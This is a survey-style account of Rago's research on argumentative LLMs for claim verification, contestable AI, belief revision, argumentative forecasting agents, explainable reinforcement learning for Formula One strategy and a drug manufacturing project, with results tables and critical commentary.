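Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built the kind of wrapper that Rago had suggested. He was one of the six authors, and the team presented the work at the AAAI conference in 2025. An argumentative large language model (ArgLLM) judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

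1. A language model writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments, which makes seven arguments in total, including the claim.
2. The model gives each argument a base score, which is its confidence that the argument is compelling. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be true.
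3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

If a claim starts at 0.5 and has a supporting argument scored 0.8 and an attacking argument scored 0.6, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5·(0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so the verdict is "true". A user who finds the supporting argument unconvincing can cut its score to 0.4, which lowers the claim's strength to 0.5 − 0.5·(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 and changes the verdict to "false". In one of the team's examples, the language model Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim because it had given a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. Reducing that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

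The usual way to get reasons from a language model is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the answer need not follow from that reasoning. An ArgLLM's answer always depends on its arguments, because a formula computes the answer from them and their scores. ArgLLMs also make the necessary knowledge easier to obtain, since the language model writes the arguments.

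Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. For comparison, they asked the models for a direct answer, a confidence score, or an answer after chain-of-thought reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for two OpenAI models, with the ArgLLMs using one argument on each side.

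| Model and claims | Direct answer | Confidence score | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM from 0.5 | ArgLLM from model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77 | 74 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 74 | 71 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85 | 82 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

The team concluded that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain-of-thought. That is fair for the version in the last column, but this version starts from the model's own confidence score for the claim, and its accuracy was within four percentage points of using that score alone across all 22 combinations of model and dataset in the study. When the claim starts at 0.5 and the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy in the table is five to nine points lower than with the confidence score alone. The arguments give users something to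 inspect and challenge, but there is little sign that they improve the model's judgement.

The more accurate version is also less transparent, because the model's starting estimate comes without reasons. If a claim starts at 0.8, the attack must exceed the support by at least 0.375 to change the verdict to "false", so users could see mostly unfavourable arguments and still get the verdict "true".

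### Where the scores come from

The main objection to ArgLLMs is that only the last step is transparent. Anyone can check that the formula turns 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.6, but the language model generated the arguments and the scores, and the graph doesn't show how. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025), which Rago co-wrote, shows how much depends on those scores. The team compared direct prompting, where the model gives a confidence score, with three more elaborate methods that generate ten responses to the same prompt and measure how much the responses vary, on the assumption that a confident model gives consistent responses.

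With GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim, one argument on each side and a starting score of 0.5 for each claim, direct prompting gave correct verdicts 74.8% of the time. Two other methods, LUQ and Eccentricity, reached 61.0% and 51.2%, the latter about the same as guessing. The language model, claims and formula were the same each time. When the claims started from the model's own estimate instead, accuracy with Eccentricity rose to 72.2%. Scores that were almost useless on their own therefore reduced accuracy only moderately, which is further evidence that accuracy depends heavily on the starting estimate.

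Direct prompting had the best accuracy in 25 of the 36 configurations, including one tie, and was never significantly worse than the best method. This supports the original design, although the team tested only small models, ran each experiment once, and had to rescale the other methods' scores in a way that probably made them less accurate. But accurate verdicts don't show that the individual scores are justified. A model could give a high score to whichever argument supports the answer it would have given without the arguments. The verdicts would then be as accurate as that answer, but the displayed reasons would have played no real part in producing it.

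Zhou and colleagues also found a flaw in the original instructions for writing arguments. The model was to write an attacking argument only if the claim had some chance of being true, so it sometimes produced no attack on claims it classed as false, which should receive a strong one. Correcting the instruction made little difference to GPT-4o mini's accuracy, but the error shows that a fault in the first step can leave out an argument without any visible sign in the calculation.

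An ArgLLM's graph therefore faithfully explains how the formula reached the verdict, but not how the language model works. This is a weaker kind of explanation than Rago's group had sought for other neural networks, where the graphs represented activity inside the model. The wrapper avoids rather than solves the problem of representing a transformer as arguments.

### Challenging a decision

Even if the model's scores are unreliable, users may benefit from being able to correct them. Freedman and colleagues proved that, under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument that favours the claim cannot lower the claim's strength, and raising the score of one that counts against it cannot increase that strength. The same holds for adding arguments. A correction may still have no effect, for instance when another argument on the same side already has a strength of 1. The guarantee also covers bad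 corrections, so a user can make a false claim pass by raising enough scores.

In the 2024 position paper *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 13 members of Toni's group including Rago, argued that a contestable system must explain its decisions, interact with the people who challenge them and correct any problem they successfully raise. The challengers must give grounds for their objections. In the paper's example, a lender refuses loans to anyone with a career break because its rules treat them as lacking continuous employment. A parent who is told only that "career breaks" counted against them has little basis for a challenge. If they can see the rule itself, they can object that it penalises parental leave, and the lender can add an exception. The team noted that EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest automated decisions.

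ArgLLMs meet part of this standard. They show which arguments led to a verdict and recalculate it after a correction, but they cannot check whether the correction is justified. A correction also changes only the graph for that claim, so the language model can repeat the mistake on the next one. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) have since built *ArgLLM-App*, an interactive version for any yes-or-no decision. Freedman and colleagues left evaluation with people to future work.

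Rago has also worked with Junqi Jiang, Francesco Leofante and Toni on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have needed to be different for them to get another result. These are harder to provide when a bank has several equally accurate models that disagree about an applicant, because a change that would reverse one model's decision may not reverse another's. If the bank follows the majority, it may have to give advice that wouldn't work for some of the majority's models, or no advice at all. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2023) treats the models and their counterfactuals as arguments. Each model and its own counterfactual support each other. Models that disagree about the applicant can attack each other, and attacks also arise between a model and any counterfactual that wouldn't change its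 decision. Users can rank the models, for example by accuracy or simplicity, and a lower-ranked model cannot attack a higher-ranked one. The method then selects the largest set of arguments that are compatible and can defend themselves against attack. This set always contains at least one counterfactual, and every counterfactual in it works for every model in it. However, the method can overrule the majority. In one example, three models reject an applicant and two accept, but the method accepts because the three rejecting models disagree about which changes would be enough. The same procedure could turn a majority approval into a rejection.

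## King's College London and current work, from 2025

Rago moved from Imperial College London to King's College London between June and November 2025, judging by the affiliations on his publications. He is a lecturer in the Department of Informatics at King's and a member of its Reasoning and Planning group. Imperial's *People* page for ADIX, a project on interactive explanations, also lists him as an Honorary Lecturer at Imperial.

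*Events, Awards and Activities* lists two workshop series that he has co-organised. ArgXAI, on argumentation for explainable AI, met in Cardiff in 2022, Hagen in 2024 and Bologna in October 2025. Arg&App, on applications of argumentation, met in Rhodes in 2023 and Melbourne in November 2025.

A discussion at the Hagen workshop led the four ArgXAI organisers to write an editorial, *Can We Move Argumentative XAI into the Research & Innovation Mainstream?* (Kampik, Rago and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that argumentative explanation had no major real-world successes. Researchers had concentrated on formal methods and often proved mathematical properties, such as that an explanation uses the smallest set of arguments that guarantees an outcome, without asking whether users wanted them. Few had run user studies, most of the software consisted of one-off prototypes, and the reviewers of their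 papers already believed in argumentation. The organisers recommended working with psychologists and industry experts, using more realistic datasets, building reusable software and submitting papers to machine learning conferences.

### How people revise their beliefs

Rago had already begun working with people outside the field on how explanations change minds. Belief revision, a branch of logic, studies how to restore consistency when new information contradicts what someone believes. One of its guiding principles is to give up as little as possible. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) tested whether people follow this principle.

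You might believe that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a colleague is worried, and then learn that the colleague is concentrating well. You could decide that the colleague isn't worried after all, or you could change the rule, perhaps because people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite their worries. The team counted dropping the fact about the colleague as the minimal revision, because the rule applies to many people and giving it up loses more information.

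Each participant worked through nine everyday problems of this kind. The last column gives the share of classifiable answers that went beyond a minimal revision.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Non-minimal revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Explain the contradiction in their own words | 83% |
| 2 | 60 | Read an explanation, then revise the beliefs | 86% |
| 3 | 60 | The same, with statements about specific cases instead of general rules | 67% |

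In the third experiment, where one change was enough to restore consistency, people changed an average of 2.1 statements for one type of problem and 2.9 for the other. Where at most two changes were needed, they changed an average of 3.8.

The first experiment is the best evidence, because participants produced the explanations themselves. In the second, every explanation described an exception to a rule, and the team told participants that it came from a trustworthy source. Anyone who accepted it had little choice but to change the rule. In the third, an exception that applies to one person may well apply to others, so changing several statements could simply be consistent. Neither experiment had a comparison group that revised its beliefs without an explanation. The result also depends on what counts as minimal. Someone who adds an exception to a rule keeps most of it, but the first two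 experiments grouped this with discarding the rule. The team acknowledged that an established theory of belief revision would treat dropping the fact and dropping the rule as equally valid.

Rago's *Publications* page lists a 2025 workshop paper by the same four researchers, *When Humans Revise Their Beliefs, Explanations Matter*, whose subtitle mentions lessons for AI alignment. Alignment usually means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Vasileiou and colleagues address a narrower question, whether a system's model of its user matches how that user reasons. They infer that a system that assumes people make minimal changes to their beliefs will misjudge what they believe after an explanation. In the example above, it might remove only "the colleague is worried" and still assume that the user expects every other worried person to struggle. The researchers plan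 to develop a revision method that starts from explanations, which they expect to be difficult to implement.

### Agents that argue with their users

A system that tracks its user's beliefs could also let the user change the system's reasoning. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou et al., 2026) proposes agents that do this. Rago wrote the paper with Vasileiou, Toni and William Yeoh (Washington University in St. Louis). It contains no experiments and appeared in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

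As in an ArgLLM, a language model generates the arguments, and a separate program, the solver, evaluates them and recalculates the result after a user's edits. The important addition is a link from each argument to the passage of text it came from, which lets a user check whether the model made the argument up. The user can't tell from these links whether the model overlooked a relevant passage.

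In their medical example, the agent recommends medication X because the patient's symptoms match condition Y and X treats Y effectively. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, a condition that makes X unsafe for them. This new argument attacks the claim that X treats Y effectively, and the solver may then recommend avoiding X and considering an alternative.

Whether it does so depends on the solver and the shape of the graph. Suppose the recommendation starts at 0.5 and has two supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.8. DF-QuAD raises the recommendation to 0.98. A contraindication of strength 1 reduces the argument about effectiveness to 0, but the matching symptoms still support the prescription, which falls only to 0.9. To reverse the recommendation, the physician must also attack it directly, which brings it down to 0.4. A solver that treats both arguments as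 necessary would reverse the recommendation after the first attack. Physicians who edit such a graph would therefore need to know whether both arguments are treated as necessary.

Vasileiou and colleagues contrast their approach with explainable AI that gives "post-hoc rationalizations" of what an opaque model has already done. They argue that even tools that let people ask what-if questions treat the model's reasoning as fixed, and they want users to work on the reasoning itself. The criticism also applies to much of Rago's earlier work, since the forging method builds argument graphs to explain models that have already produced their outputs.

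The paper lists several unsolved problems. Existing benchmarks test single tasks, such as extracting arguments from a text, but not whether a person and an agent make better decisions together than either would alone. Checking and correcting the arguments might take longer than doing the work unaided, or demand more mental effort. Agents must show which conclusions rest on strong evidence and which on speculation, without making users too trusting or too sceptical. Designers also have to decide who starts a dialogue, how to resolve disagreements and when to stop, while keeping costs down and protecting private data. An agent could also produce arguments that look like good legal or medical reasoning but break the rules of the profession.

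### Forecasting with several language models

Since 2022, Rago has worked with Toni and others on forecasting, where researchers can check verdicts against what later happened. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) extended ArgLLMs by giving the models news articles to draw on when writing arguments and by merging the argument graphs of several agents into one.

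The merging step groups arguments that make a similar point and have the same relation to the same target. Each group becomes one argument, with the average or highest of the group's base scores. In the team's example, two agents each give a claim a base score of 0.5. The first agent's graph has an attacker scored 0.2 and a supporter scored 0.8. The second has a similar attacker scored 0.7 and a different supporter scored 0.4. It also has two arguments supporting the attacker, scored 0.3 and 0.1, which are similar to each other. Averaging gives the merged attacker a score of 0.45 and its merged supporter 0.2. DF-QuAD would give the claim a strength of 0.80 in the first graph, 0.29 in the second and 0.66 in the merged one. The merged graph counts the shared objection only once and keeps both of the claim's supporters.

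The team used 2,923 claims from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (GJOpen) and 388 from Metaculus, a similar site. For each claim, they retrieved up to five article summaries from *The New York Times* or *The Guardian*, all dated before the question closed. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for single agents with one layer of arguments and a starting score of 0.5.

| Model | Metaculus, no news | Metaculus, NYT | Metaculus, Guardian | GJOpen, no news | GJOpen, NYT | GJOpen, Guardian |
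|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 66 | 71 | 69 | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| Mistral | 61 | 79 | 79 | 65 | 65 | 66 |
| Gemma | 76 | 81 | 80 | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| Gemma 2 | 68 | 81 | 81 | 79 | 76 | 78 |
| Llama 3 | 81 | 81 | 79 | 78 | 78 | 79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81 | 78 | 79 | 74 | 72 | 71 |

On Metaculus, news articles brought the weaker models up to the level of the stronger ones but did not raise the best score. On GJOpen, they made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. The team also used the summaries themselves as arguments, but this scored below 50% on GJOpen, which they attributed to the summaries' lack of argumentative structure.

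Merging also had mixed results. On GJOpen, when claims started from the models' own estimates, Llama 3 scored 75% and Gemma 57%, and together they scored 78% using the highest base scores. On Metaculus, with a starting score of 0.5, Llama 3 scored 81% and Mistral 61%, but together they scored only 61%. Gorur and colleagues found that adding a third agent often helped, especially on GJOpen, though the trio did not always beat its best member. Users therefore still need to know which models to combine, a question the team left for future work.

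These percentages are also hard to judge because the main results include no human forecasters and no baseline that always answers "no", which would do well if most claims in a set were false. The team chose small, older models so that the events would fall after their training data ended. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that other systems combining retrieval with reasoning have approached the accuracy of human forecasters on selected sets of questions.

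### Formula One race strategy

Rago's Formula One research took him back to Mercedes, where he had once been a race strategist. For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*, Thomas, Jiang and colleagues (2025) worked with four of the team's staff and used its race simulator. Teams can't alter a car during a race, but they can choose when to change its tyres and which type to fit. Soft tyres are fastest at first but wear out soonest, hard tyres last longest, and medium tyres are in between. Teams normally plan several strategies before the race and test them in millions of simulations, so the plans can't adapt to events on the track.

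The team's model, RSRL (Race Strategy Reinforcement Learning), chooses every lap whether to stay out or stop for soft, medium or hard tyres. Its inputs include tyre wear, the gaps to other cars, the share of the race completed, and whether a safety car is slowing the field. The model is a neural network with a memory of earlier laps, which helps it detect whether it is catching the car ahead. It learns to estimate each choice's future reward by trial and error in simulated races.

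Most of the reward comes at the end of the race and is 100 times the championship points for the finishing position, so a win earns 2,500. The model also gets 1 for an ordinary lap, loses 10 for each stop after the first valid one, and loses 1,000 for breaking the rules, for example by never switching to a different type of tyre. This rewards points rather than average position. An even chance of finishing first or eleventh earns 1,250 on average, while a certain fifth place earns only 1,000, even though the average position in the first case is sixth.

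The main test simulated one race, the 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix, with a car whose pace suggested an average finish of P5.5, halfway between fifth and sixth. Over 1,920 simulations, RSRL's average finish was P5.33, compared with P5.63 for the best baseline, which picked at random from strategies published on the Formula One website, and P5.86 for Mercedes' own model.

Thomas and colleagues had trained that version of RSRL on the same track. They then trained three other versions on one, two and nine tracks and tested them on 14 tracks. The table gives average finishing positions, where lower is better.

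| Model | Japan | Bahrain | All 14 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSRL, trained on Japan | 4.45 | 9.62 | 8.99 |
| RSRL, trained on Japan and Bahrain | 3.75 | 6.47 | 10.75 |
| RSRL, trained on nine tracks | 4.94 | 6.45 | 5.88 |
| Published strategies | 6.42 | 5.63 | 6.31 |
| Mercedes' model | 6.22 | 5.86 | 5.39 |

The specialised models did badly on unfamiliar tracks. In Abu Dhabi, the version trained on Japan typically stopped three times within about five laps. Training on nine tracks mostly fixed this, but that version was still behind Mercedes' model overall and behind both baselines in Bahrain. All three versions had the same training time, so longer training might narrow the gap.

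The team explained RSRL's choices in three ways, none of which uses argumentation. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences of events, scores how much each input contributed to a choice. VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate the model, and the third method uses such a tree to find the smallest change that would lead to a different choice. On lap 10 in Bahrain, RSRL stayed out. TimeSHAP gave the most weight to the lap number, followed by the gap to the car ahead. According to the third method, RSRL would have switched to soft tyres about four and a half laps later, around the lap on which Max Verstappen, who won the real race, stopped for them.

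Thomas and colleagues took the tree's 92.6% agreement with RSRL as evidence of faithfulness, but the figure is misleading. RSRL stays out on most laps, so a tree that always stayed out would have agreed 93.3% of the time. When RSRL stopped, the tree made the same choice in only 45 of 342 cases. The tree is therefore little help in explaining the decisions that strategists most need to understand, and the same doubt applies to the third method. The team judged for themselves how easy the explanations were to follow and did not test them on strategists.

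King's College London's *AI-driven race strategy could give Formula One teams competitive advantage* (2026) announced a longer version in the journal *Machine Learning* in June 2026. It reports that the models learned to "undercut" rivals without direct training in the tactic. To undercut, a driver stops before the car ahead and gains time on fresh tyres while the rival is still on worn ones. Both lose about the same time in the pits, so the driver who stopped first may be ahead once the rival has stopped too. Rago suggested that such AI support could free strategists to concentrate on other factors and might soon be crucial to winning championships.

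### Designing drug manufacturing with argumentative agents

Unlike the Formula One work, a new project combines reinforcement learning with argumentation. In April 2026, King's College London announced that Rago, Toni and Alexei Lapkin, a chemical engineer at Cambridge, had won £800,000 for it from the Alchemy Frontier Fund (*King's Computer Scientist part of major new grant to scale up drug production with AI*). The drug company AstraZeneca and a start-up, Chemical Data Intelligence, support the project. It was one of three that the fund chose from 50 applications, according to Ntumba's *Imperial researcher awarded Alchemy Frontier Funding to develop explainable AI for pharmaceutical manufacturing*.

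The project deals with turning laboratory reactions into factory processes. Making these processes reliable and compliant with quality rules can be hard, and good data on them are scarce. The team plans to build agents that propose and compare process designs, learn from results from an automated simulator developed at Cambridge, and use computational argumentation to reach decisions they can explain. An ontology, a formal description of chemical processes and how they relate, will supply expert knowledge. Human experts will check the agents' proposals, and Lapkin says in the University of Cambridge's *AI meets chemical engineering* that the aim is to extend expert judgement rather than replace it.

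In the Formula One study, the team could not reward good decisions during a race because their value became clear only at the finish. Argumentation could help with this problem. Kampik and colleagues point to a method from a 2014 paper, co-written by Toni, that could use experts' arguments to give a learning agent extra rewards before the final result. In chemistry, such arguments might steer an agent away from a process that experts know will fail at factory scale.

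The project will run for two years. The team plans to benchmark the system on several tasks in process development, including scaling up, and to try the approach in other areas of chemical and materials manufacturing.
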